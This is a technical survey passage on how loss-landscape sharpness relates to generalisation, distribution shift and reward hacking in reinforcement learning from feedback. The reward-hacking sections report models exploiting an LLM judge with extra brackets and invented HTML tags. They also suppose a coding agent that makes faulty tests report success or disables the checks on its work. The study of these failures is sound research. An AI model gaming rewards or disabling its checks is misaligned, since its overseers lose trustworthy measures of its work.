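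Counting bits solves the rescaling problem in the two-weight network. The tolerance of $u$ is proportional to $1/v$ and that of $v$ to $1/u$, so their product, and therefore the number of bits, is the same everywhere on the curve $uv=1$. But rescaling can still change the bit count when layers differ in size. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer of 1,000 weights by 10 and dividing the next layer, of 100 weights, by 10 leaves the function unchanged. A thousand tolerances grow tenfold while only a hundred shrink tenfold, so the description becomes about 3,000 bits shorter.

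Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a weight's tolerance by the network's outputs on all possible inputs, but their algorithm estimates it from the training inputs. This gap matters more for distribution shift than the previous one. A weight attached to an input that is always zero in training affects no training output, so it appears to need no precision. If that input later becomes active, the weight's value can strongly affect the output.

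Their own tests were favourable, though small. In one, the training set had 200 points, about 5% of them mislabelled. Networks trained to find flat minima came within 0.25 percentage points of the lowest achievable error rate, while ordinarily trained networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 points above it. The flat-minimum networks had also stopped using an irrelevant input.

They also predicted the direction of the German stock index, training on one period and testing on a later one, which is close to a test under natural shift. With training data from 1966 to 1972 and test data from 1973 to 1990, flat-minimum search scored 43.6 on average, where 100 means predicting every movement correctly. Weight decay, a simple penalty on large weights, scored 43.5. On weekly data, tested on 1991 to 1993, flat-minimum search scored 21.3 and weight decay scored 13.0. These are averages over seven and ten runs on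 a single index, so they are weak evidence either way.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

Both arguments so far are informal at some step. PAC-Bayes theory, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", provides actual theorems. One chooses a distribution $P$ over weights, called the prior, before seeing the training data. After training, one chooses a second distribution $Q$, typically the trained weights $w$ plus Gaussian noise $\nu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound is

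$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu} L_{\mathcal D}(w+\nu) \le L_S(w) + \big[\mathbb{E}_{\nu} L_S(w+\nu) - L_S(w)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L_S$ is the loss on the $n$ training examples and $L_{\mathcal D}$ is the expected loss on the distribution they came from. The term in square brackets is average-case sharpness. As *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) explains, the prior must not depend on the training data, and the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the training data.

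The last term also favours flat minima. If $P$ is Gaussian noise of the same size around the initial weights $w_0$, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) gives the KL divergence as $\|w-w_0\|^2/2\sigma^2$. More noise therefore makes this term smaller but the sharpness term larger. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, the weights have moved a distance of 10, and we want 95% confidence. The last term is then 0.22 with $\sigma=0.1$ and 2.24 with $\sigma=0.01$. The larger value makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only for a minimum flat enough to tolerate the larger noise.

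The guarantee applies to the network with noise added to its weights, but people would use the network without the noise. To extend the guarantee to that network, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) adds the condition that noise in the weights does not lower the expected test loss. This is plausible for a well-trained model on data like its training data. On shifted data, the trained weights may be far from a minimum, and some noise could even lower the loss.

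The bound has two parts, sharpness and a KL term. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) finds that sharpness alone does not account for how networks generalise when some train on true labels and others on random ones, and recommends considering it together with the KL term. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* traces the rescaling problem to this kind of KL-based argument. Because the bound is only an upper limit, a sharp minimum with a poor guarantee may still generalise well.

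Attempts to predict generalisation from sharpness and complexity together have had mixed results. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* tested two formulas that combine sharpness and weight norm into one number. Their rank correlations with the models' actual generalisation were 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the formulas were at fault and kept the two quantities separate. They looked at pairs of models in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and checked whether that model also had the smaller gap between training and test loss.

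Sharpness usually predicted generalisation when it was measured suitably, although some settings remained unexplained. Measuring it with larger perturbations often gave much better predictions than using infinitesimal ones, and the size of the perturbation typically mattered far more than the choice between the trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian. These results are good support for the PAC-Bayes view of generalisation, but they all concern test data from the training distribution.

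### Changes to inputs as changes to weights

The remaining argument deals directly with altered inputs. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that changing a classifier's weights moves its decision boundary. If the training loss stays low after such a change, the boundary is probably some way from the training examples, so small changes to those examples should also be harmless.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, make part of this exact. Let a layer multiply its input features $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let a matrix $A$ describe a change of the features from $x$ to $x+Ax$. Then

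$$W(x+Ax) = (W+WA)\,x.$$

For example, weights of $(2,1)$ and features of $(1,3)$ give an output of 5. Raising the first feature by 10% gives 5.2, and so does raising the first weight by 10%. Changing the network's weights therefore shows how it responds to such a change in its inputs.

The next step is to average over many possible changes. Petzka and colleagues take $A$ to be a random rotation (or reflection) multiplied by a small number $\delta$. For a layer with a single output and weight vector $w$, the resulting weight change has length $\delta\|w\|$ and points in a random direction. At a minimum, its average effect on the loss is

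$$\frac{\delta^2}{2m}\,\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + O(\delta^3),$$

where $m$ is the number of features. The product $\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is relative flatness for a single output. Despite the name, a higher value means a sharper minimum.

The result holds only if the correct label stays the same when the features change slightly. In a synthetic experiment, Petzka and colleagues varied the distance between two classes and drew 100 datasets of 500 examples at each distance. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap as the classes moved further apart. The correlation disappeared when nearby points often had different labels. *FAM* (2023), which uses relative flatness as a training penalty, states the same condition.

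Extending the argument from altered training examples to new ones also requires a representative training set, meaning that small neighbourhoods around its examples cover the data distribution well. The identity doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to changes that a single matrix can produce in all the examples at once. The formula also averages over random directions, while a real shift usually has a particular direction.

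### What a shifted distribution adds

The four arguments depend on the training distribution to different degrees. The shifted-surface argument, as *ZENITH* states it, and the PAC-Bayes bound both assume that test data come from the training distribution. The description-length argument assumes only that the training data are informative about the test data, but it gives no way to measure how informative they remain after a shift. The weight-input identity holds for any data, but Petzka and colleagues rely on the training distribution when they use it to bound the generalisation gap.

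If the model will meet a different distribution, a bound on its loss needs an extra term for the distance between the two. Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, cite a classical version,

$$L_T(f) \le \hat L_S(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F} + O\!\left(\sqrt{d'/n}\right),$$

where $L_T$ is the expected loss on the new (target) distribution, $\hat L_S$ is the training loss, and $d'$ measures the size of the set $\mathcal F$ of functions that the network could have learned. To find the distance $d_{\mathcal F\Delta\mathcal F}$, one takes two functions from $\mathcal F$ and compares how often they disagree on the old data and on the new. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair shows. If two functions agree on every training image but disagree on 30% of the shifted ones, the bound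 rises by at least 0.3.

This distance depends on the full set of functions the network could have learned, so finding a flatter minimum does not reduce it. Bounds of this kind also assume that some single function does well on both distributions, or else they include an additional term.

### A bound that includes sharpness

Zou and colleagues set out to give the trained model's sharpness a role. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells and let $\epsilon$ be the most that the loss can differ between a training example and any other point in the same cell. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

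$$L_T \le \hat L_S + M D + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The distance $D$ compares the share of training examples in each cell with the share of target examples there, and adds up the differences. If two cells hold 70% and 30% of the training data but 50% each of the target data, then $D=0.4$. If every example shifts only within its own cell, $D=0$.

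Sharpness enters through a second theorem, which bounds $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\rho^2}{2L^2}\left(\left[n' + O\!\left(\frac{p}{h}\right)\right]\kappa + \frac{4\rho}{3}\right), \qquad \kappa = \|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Here $p$ is the number of inputs, $h$ is the number of hidden units, and $n' \le n$. The constant $L$ limits how quickly the curvature of the loss can change as the example changes within a cell. The theorem assumes that the worst-fitted training example in each cell lies within $\rho/L$ of a point where the loss is minimal.

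It also assumes a convex loss and a very simple network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Even then, the result holds only with some probability over the random hidden weights. Zou and colleagues extend the relationship to ridge regression and a two-layer diagonal linear network, but acknowledge that they lack a theorem for general networks.

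Sharpness affects only the term $2\epsilon$, which covers changes within a cell. When the shift moves examples from one cell to another, $MD$ rises by the same amount for a flat model as for a sharp one. Smaller cells reduce $\epsilon$, but then more examples cross between cells and $K$ grows.

A large $K$ makes the bound much looser. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues use 500 training examples and set $K$ to 1,000, which makes the final term alone about $5M$, or five times the largest possible loss. The bound therefore guarantees nothing in that experiment, though it may still help in choosing between models. Reducing the final term to $0.1M$ with the same number of cells would take about 1.25 million examples.

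That experiment used synthetic data with two groups of 100 features. One group reflected the label, and the other reflected an attribute that matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. As the model grew, the classical bound kept rising and the new one stayed level. This is an improvement, as Zou and colleagues say, but the new bound was still far too high to be informative.

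They also tested ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\beta$ on the squared size of the weights. They trained on 50 examples, then gradually rotated the true weight vector to simulate a shift. Models with a larger penalty had a lower $\kappa$ and a lower loss under the shift. But the penalty raises $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, so these minima are sharper as measured by the ordinary Hessian, and $\kappa$ falls only because the weights shrink.

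Shrinking the weights helps here regardless of how sharpness relates to robustness, because the true weights have the opposite sign after half a turn. If the true weights have length 1 and the inputs are standard normal, a model that had learned the original weights perfectly would have an expected squared error of 4. With those weights halved, the error would be 2.25, and a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

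The image experiments are more relevant. On handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 15 degrees, Zou and colleagues held out one angle at a time and trained four-layer networks with four methods, including SWAD, which seeks flat minima. They also examined 18 models trained on tissue slides, with one hospital held out for testing, and 60 models for each of four visual styles of everyday objects. In all three cases, flatter models tended to be more accurate on the held-out data. However, the theorem does not cover the trained networks, and for the slides and objects the researchers measured only the sharpness of the last layer. Experiments are needed to find out whether the correlation holds more widely, since the bound cannot show this.

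### A counterexample with two features

There are also shifts for which no landscape measure could work. Suppose each training example has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $y$, and all three are always equal, either $+1$ or $-1$. In a photograph, $x_1$ might stand for the shape of an animal and $x_2$ for the background it usually appears against. A linear model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its average squared loss on the training data is

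$$L(w) = (w_1+w_2-1)^2.$$

The weights $(1,0)$ use only the first feature and the weights $(0,1)$ only the second. Both fit perfectly. The Hessian is the same everywhere,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 4 and 0. Scaling the entries by the weights, as adaptive sharpness does, leaves a single entry of 2 in each case, in the first position for $(1,0)$ and in the last for $(0,1)$, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 for both. Relative flatness is 4 for both.

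Now let $x_2$ flip its sign at test time while $x_1$ still equals $y$. The model with weights $(1,0)$ still predicts $y$, so its squared error is 0. The model with weights $(0,1)$ predicts $-y$, so its squared error is 4. If $x_1$ had flipped instead, the errors would be swapped.

Swapping the two features leaves the training set unchanged but turns the model $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. Any measure that treats the two coordinates alike and uses only the training data must therefore give both models the same value. This includes the learning coefficient and every form of sharpness. Telling the models apart requires outside information, such as data from a second environment or knowledge of which feature causes the label.

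Flipping the sign of $x_2$ corresponds to a matrix $A$ whose only nonzero entry is $-2$, in the second diagonal position. The equivalent change of weights, given by the weight-input identity, takes $(0,1)$ to $(0,-1)$ but leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged, so we can use the identity to distinguish the two models if we know $A$. Relative flatness loses this information because it averages over random directions, and the average is the same for both models.

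Choosing the flattest solution does not solve the problem. With weights of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the training loss is still zero, relative flatness falls from 4 to 2, and the largest adaptive eigenvalue falls from 2 to 1. After the flip, this model always predicts zero and has an error of 1. Spreading the weight across both features is a reasonable hedge when either might fail, but it is worse than relying on the feature that stays reliable.

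Real features may be less symmetrical, and flatness could then distinguish between the two models, but it would not necessarily favour the right one. Suppose that $x_2$ is three times as large in training, so $x_2=3y$. The second model then needs a weight of only $\tfrac13$, and its relative flatness is about 2.2, compared with 20 for the first. Relative flatness now favours the model that uses the larger feature, even if that feature is the background. Adaptive sharpness is still 2 for both models.

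## Reward hacking as convergence to a sharp maximum

When a language model is trained on a reward, the relevant landscape is the expected proxy reward as a function of the model's parameters. Researchers call the model a policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and they call each answer an action. Training moves the policy toward a maximum of this reward, rather than a minimum of a loss. Several researchers have proposed that reward-hacking policies tend to be at sharp maxima, where they score far higher than slightly different policies.

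### Why a hack might stand out from its neighbours

Suppose a model writes summaries and its reward model overrates one stock phrase. An accurate and readable summary depends on many choices that must fit together, so making a few words more likely should improve it only slightly. Making the stock phrase more likely is an equally small change, but it can raise the score a lot. An unusually large gain from a small change therefore suggests that the policy has found an error in the reward.

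This reasoning concerns the probabilities of answers and does not necessarily apply to parameters. The network's mapping from parameters to probabilities stretches some directions and compresses others, so a policy might earn much more reward than policies with similar probabilities but about the same reward as policies with similar parameters.

Even if hacks are sharp, a preference for flatness will not always avoid them. Take a landscape with one parameter and two bell-shaped peaks, an intended one with height 1 and width 1 and a hacked one with height 2 and width 0.1. Plain optimisation prefers the hack if it can reach both. Now score each point by its average reward under random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A peak of height $a$ and width $w$ then scores

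$$\frac{a\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

at its centre. With $\sigma=0.3$ the intended peak scores 0.96 and the hack 0.63, so the preference works. With $\sigma=0.1$ the hack is ahead again, at 1.41 against 0.995. If the hack were as wide as the intended peak, it would win at every noise level.

### Flat rewards and noisy actions

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a link between parameters and actions for simulated robots. Their policy computes an average action for each situation and adds random noise. A small change $\epsilon$ in the parameters changes the average action by about $J\epsilon$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the average action with respect to the parameters. If the reward stays constant when the parameters move, it must also stay constant under the changes in action that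 those moves produce. For a flat region of radius $\mathcal E$, Lee and Yoon give the size of the action disturbance that the policy tolerates as

$$\Delta^* \le \|J\|\,\mathcal E + O(\mathcal E^2).$$

This inequality gives an upper bound on the tolerated disturbance, but guaranteeing robustness would require a lower bound. Suppose, for example, that a unit change in the parameters can move a robot's hip by 10 units but its knee by only 0.1. A flat region of radius 0.1 then covers disturbances of up to 1 unit at the hip but only 0.01 at the knee.

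Lee and Yoon trained three simulated robots both with PPO, a standard method, and with PPO plus sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains on the worst nearby parameters. For a two-legged runner, adding sharpness-aware minimisation cut the largest Hessian eigenvalue from about 15,200 to 276. When they added noise to the actions, the PPO runner's score dropped from 4,758 to 1,469, while the flatter policy's dropped from 6,523 to 4,949. In a navigation task, the PPO policy took the shortest route through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the flatter policy kept a safe distance from them.

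Lee and Yoon also added random noise to the reward during training, which is closer to reward hacking, and tested the resulting policies with the clean reward. The PPO runner scored 23% lower than after training on a clean reward, and the flatter policy scored 8% lower. However, the noise averaged zero for every policy, so the best policy was unchanged and there was no error to exploit. For rewards that change systematically, Lee and Yoon offer only what they call an informal link.

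### From a flat maximum to an accurate proxy

Ackermann and colleagues extend the argument to systematic errors. They want the policy to stay where the proxy reward is accurate, but measuring its accuracy would require new preference comparisons whenever the policy changed. They therefore penalise the gradient instead:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward, $\phi$ the policy's parameters and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. Their justification has three steps.

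**Gradient regularisation favours flat maxima.** It penalises the squared gradient, which is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, however sharp. Noise in training keeps the parameters slightly off the top, where the penalty is larger for sharper peaks. At a distance $x$ from the top of a parabola with curvature $h$, the squared gradient is $h^2x^2$. At a distance of 0.1, this is 0.01 for a curvature of 1 and 100 for a curvature of 100.

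**Flat maxima make sharp pairs of actions rare.** A sharp pair consists of two actions that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have proxy rewards that differ by more than $K$. Lee and Yoon required a constant reward throughout the flat region, while Ackermann and colleagues let it drop by up to $\hat L$. They assume that the policy adds Gaussian noise $Z$ to an average action, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If the flat region covers action changes of up to $D$, the slope at the average action is at most

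$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb E\|Z\|.$$

No sharp pair can then lie entirely within a distance $r=(K/\delta-G)/\beta$ of the average action. At least one of the two actions must fall outside, which gives

$$P(\text{sharp pair}) \le 2\,P(\|Z\|>r).$$

In an example with a one-dimensional action, a noise level of 0.1, $\beta=1$ and $D=0.2$, a pair counts as sharp if its actions are within 0.5 of each other and its rewards differ by more than 0.3. If the reward drops by at most 0.02 across the flat region, $r$ is 0.32 and at most 0.3% of pairs are sharp. If the reward can drop by 0.06, $r$ falls to 0.12 and the upper limit rises to 46%.

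**Each sharp pair is an error in the proxy.** This step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between actions. Two actions within $\delta$ of each other then differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, where $K > L\delta$, the proxy difference is larger than the true difference.

To turn this into a loss, Ackermann and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training reward models. It converts a difference in reward, $x$, into a probability of preference, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss is high when the proxy gives a low probability to the preferred answer. The excess over the loss of the true reward satisfies

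$$\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(\tilde R)-\mathcal L_{\text{BT}}(R^*) \ge 2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P,$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, $R^*$ the true reward and $P$ the probability of a sharp pair. With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.2$ and $P=0.1$, the proxy predicts a preference of at least 88% for one member of each sharp pair, when the true rewards justify at most 55%. The difference is 0.331, and the excess loss is at least $2\times0.331^2\times0.1\approx0.022$. That is small next to the loss of 0.69 from treating every pair as a coin toss.

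Many sharp pairs prove that the proxy is inaccurate, but because the inequality is only a lower bound, a proxy with few sharp pairs can still be inaccurate. For example, a proxy equal to minus the true reward ranks every pair backwards, but it changes no faster than the true reward does, so it has no sharp pairs of this kind and the bound is zero.

An accurate proxy does not guarantee good answers either, because the loss compares pairs of answers that the policy produces. If the policy gives the same bad answer every time, both answers in each pair have equal rewards under the proxy and under the true reward, so the excess loss is zero.

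### Resetting the reference model

A KL penalty lowers the reward by $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the reference model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the slope constant above.) Ackermann and colleagues first tried a variant, reference resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference. They hypothesised that training for a long time between resets lowers the gradient without an explicit penalty.

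The policy was Pythia 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model replaced human judges. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and a proxy reward model learned from these labels. The measure of sharpness was the largest drop in proxy reward across 32 random perturbations of the policy's parameters. Random perturbations can easily miss the worst direction, so this is a weak version of worst-case sharpness.

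After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while the reward climbed. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and the proxy's loss on the policy's current summaries all fell. The theory predicts this pattern. But all three also depend on the time since the last reset, so their falling together does not show that flatness made the proxy more accurate.

Ackermann and colleagues found better evidence in a further experiment, which varied the strength of the gradient penalty directly. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on the same task. Stronger penalties gave a lower proxy loss, measured on 4,096 pairs of answers. With a strong penalty, the loss fell below its value at the start of training, which did not happen with a KL penalty or with resets.

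Resets improved the summaries in three of four comparisons. Pythia 1B's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62% with an ordinary KL penalty to 78% with resets. It also rose for a larger Pythia model and the smaller of two Qwen models, but stayed at about 82% for the larger Qwen model.

Resets might simply amount to a weaker KL penalty. If training reaches the best policy in every round, the policy after $k$ rounds is

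$$\pi_k(a\mid s) \propto \pi_1(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(k\,\tilde R(s,a)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_1$ is the initial model, $s$ the prompt and $a$ the answer. Five rounds with $\beta=0.3$ should therefore end at the same policy as one long run with $\beta=0.06$. When Ackermann and colleagues compared these settings, the proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the true reward, as the larger model scored it, was much higher with resets. A weaker penalty therefore does not explain the whole benefit. Gradually reducing the penalty recovered some of the improvement. They suggest that resets also help by keeping the policy near the good region found in the previous round, so flatness may not be the only cause.

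### Penalising the gradient directly

For the remaining experiments, Ackermann and colleagues applied the gradient penalty explicitly and dropped the KL penalty. To reduce the squared gradient, they used the same two-gradient estimate as for Hessian–vector products, shifting the parameters slightly along the gradient.

They tested the method on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The figures below are win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and test accuracies for GSM8K. For GSM8K, the reward came from either a language model that judged the answers or a rule that checked them.

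| Task and model size | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with a judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |
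| GSM8K with a rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |

The clearest reward hacking occurred with the language-model judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that was given the correct solution and scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early and then declined. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The larger model's accuracy ended at 1.9%, far below its level before training. A KL penalty prevented this collapse, and gradient regularisation achieved accuracy about 12 percentage points higher than the KL penalty did.

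That comparison used one run per method at the larger size, and the researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for it. At the smaller size, they ran each method three times, and gradient regularisation led the KL penalty by 17 points, well beyond the variation between runs.

The AlpacaFarm results are less decisive. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5B model, and the win rate with a KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, a much larger spread than the differences between methods. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times but lost to resets, 40.2% to 42.4%, when the reward model was most accurate. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final answers, so the experiment tests how well the policy matched GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences rather than people's.

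Gradient regularisation also helped when a rule checked the answers and there was no judge to exploit. Some of this gain may still count as less reward hacking, because the reward included points for formatting, which the unpenalised policy over-optimised. On the harder MATH dataset, Ackermann and colleagues regard the unpenalised model's focus on easy questions as a kind of hacking. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without a penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with one. But the unpenalised model's accuracy fell on most of the easier groups too, so unstable training could also explain the result.

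In theory, the method should sample new answers after moving the parameters and before computing the second gradient, but Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. When they tried new samples on the summarisation task, the best score fell from 58.4% to 53.0%, which they attribute to noisier gradients. If these scores are win rates like the earlier ones, both are below the 62% that Pythia 1B achieved with a KL penalty, though the runs may have differed in length. The paper's title in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML is *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Another version uses "mitigates" instead of "prevents", which fits the evidence better.

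### Sharp rewards in image generation

Image generators can also exploit a reward model. Some training methods pass the reward model's gradient back through the generated image, so the generator learns which changes to the pixels would raise the score. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare this to an adversarial attack. They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ at an image $x$ as the largest drop within a small distance $\rho$,

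$$r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon).$$

This measures sensitivity to the image, with all parameters fixed, so it is a different quantity from the policy's sharpness.

Kim and Sim trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise one reward model's score and used two others as substitutes for human preference. Over the course of training, reward sharpness correlated with their scores at −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations are only suggestive because, as in the summarisation experiment, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

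Their remedy is to train on the reward after a small harmful change to both the image and the generator's weights. For example, on one set of prompts, the training method AlignProp alone raised the reward it trained on from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered a substitute score from 20.6 to 20.2, a mild case of reward hacking. With the remedy, the training reward rose to 32.0 and the substitute score to 21.5.

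The training reward rose much further with the remedy, whereas only removing the gains from hacking should have lowered it. The smoother gradients therefore probably also made the optimisation more effective. In a study with 17 people, images from the modified methods won 57% to 68% of comparisons, though Kim and Sim consider the study too small for firm conclusions.

### Other ways to favour broad maxima

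Evolution strategies favour broad maxima without computing a gradient. They add random noise to the parameters, measure the reward of each altered model, and move towards the alterations that earned high rewards. On average, this increases the noise-averaged reward, which was higher at the wider peak in the two-peak example. The method might therefore avoid narrow hacks if the noise is large enough.

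One commenter on a LessWrong post, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, doubts that reward hacks are more brittle than other strategies. The commenter argues that hacking is not a natural category for the model or the reward function, so there is no reason to expect it to have a simple signature such as sensitivity to parameter changes. A reply points to evidence that evolution strategies reach different solutions from reinforcement learning, but a different solution may still be a hack. The first commenter proposes comparing the reward around hacked solutions with the reward elsewhere, which would be a more direct test.

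The Lipschitz assumption addresses this objection. If the true reward changes slowly between similar answers, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error, even though the proxy alone doesn't show that it is one. How convincing this argument is depends on whether the assumption holds for the task.

Flatness could also help for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the reward. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) added sharpness-aware minimisation to training on maths problems with automatically checked answers. Ordinary training of this kind makes already common correct answers more likely and neglects rare ones. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the average rise in loss under random weight noise from 0.44 to 0.06. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, though the margins of error overlap. Its single-attempt accuracy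 fell slightly, from 15.6% to 15.2%.

Although Kim and colleagues did not test reward hacking, their result suggests another explanation for some of the gains from gradient regularisation. The regularisation may stop the policy from settling on a few answers too early.

### Distances between answers

The theory is awkward to apply to language models. A robot's actions are lists of numbers, so one can add Gaussian noise to them and measure the distance between them. A language model's answers are sequences of discrete tokens, which can't be averaged and have no obvious distance between them. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations.

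Maths problems show why the choice of distance matters. "The answer is 72" and "The answer is 73" are almost the same text, but only one can be right. If the distance between them is small, the true reward changes sharply over a short distance, so $L$ must be large and the bound is weak. If the distance is large, the two answers don't count as close, despite their similar text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for a single correct answer may violate their assumption. The strongest experimental evidence for gradient regularisation therefore comes from a task that the theory may not cover.

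### Maxima that are flat but wrong

A proxy reward can also be wrong across a broad region. For example, the score from a reward model that overvalues length may rise gently and then level off. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could encourage reward hacking there, and that a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no proxy reward that behaves this way. However, Gao and colleagues' explanation of overoptimisation does not require a narrow peak.

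A hack can also become flat simply because the policy has fully adopted it. Suppose that the policy chooses between an honest answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a hacked answer with a proxy reward of 10. If it gives the hacked answer with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a single parameter, the slope of the expected reward is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=9\,p\,(1-p).$$

The slope is 2.25 when the policy hacks half the time, 0.09 when it hacks 99% of the time, and 0.0009 at 99.99%. A rising gradient norm may therefore reveal a hack that is beginning, as it did in the GSM8K experiment, but fail to reveal one that is complete. Adding the penalty before the policy has adopted the hack should be more useful than measuring sharpness afterwards.

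### Heavy-tailed errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute Goodhart failures to very large errors in the proxy, and their explanation does not depend on the shape of the landscape around the policy.

Large errors in the proxy reward can make a KL penalty ineffective. Suppose that under the initial model the proxy's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 100 points of proxy reward from them, but its KL divergence from the initial model is only about 0.13. With errors above a million and a probability of 0.1%, the gain is at least 1,000 points and the divergence falls to 0.02. The proxy reward can thus grow without limit with almost no KL divergence, while at least 99% of the answers stay as they were. If the errors were normally distributed with a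 standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.13 could raise the average error by no more than about 0.5.

This undermines the KL penalty, but not necessarily gradient regularisation. When a policy has a 1% chance of earning 10,000 points, a small change in that probability has a large effect on the expected reward, so the landscape is steep in that direction. A gradient penalty could discourage the hack where a KL penalty would not.

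Severe reward hacking does not require heavy tails either. The GSM8K judge's scores could not go above 5, so its errors had a fixed maximum, yet training against it reduced the larger model's accuracy to 1.9%. The KL penalty helped a great deal in this case.

### Capable agents and larger models

More capable models may find hacks that are less sensitive to parameter changes. A weak coding agent rewarded for passing tests might discover one odd string that makes a faulty test report success, and a slight change to its parameters would stop it from producing that string. A stronger agent might learn to find and disable whatever checks its work, correcting its own mistakes along the way. It would still succeed after a small parameter change, though by a somewhat different method, so its reward would stay high across a broad region of parameter space. A stronger agent also explores more strategies,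 so it is more likely to find a hack that works across a broad region, even if most hacks do not.

The experiments so far provide little evidence about such agents. Ackermann and colleagues trained language models of up to three billion parameters but measured sharpness only in Pythia 1B. Kim and colleagues also trained models of up to three billion parameters and measured flatness in one with 1.5 billion. None of the studies of rewards discussed above measured sharpness in a language model with more than three billion parameters. Sharpness can be measured in larger models, as Liu and colleagues did in *No Free Efficiency* for models with seven billion parameters.

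## Whether sharpness predicts accuracy under distribution shift

If sharpness measures robustness, then among models trained for the same task, the flatter ones should make fewer errors when the data distribution changes. Researchers can test this without a new training method by measuring the sharpness of many trained models and comparing it with each model's error on test data. Early studies used test data from the training distribution and mostly found that flatter models made fewer errors. Later work with larger models and shifted data often found no relationship or the opposite one.

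### Comparing two rankings

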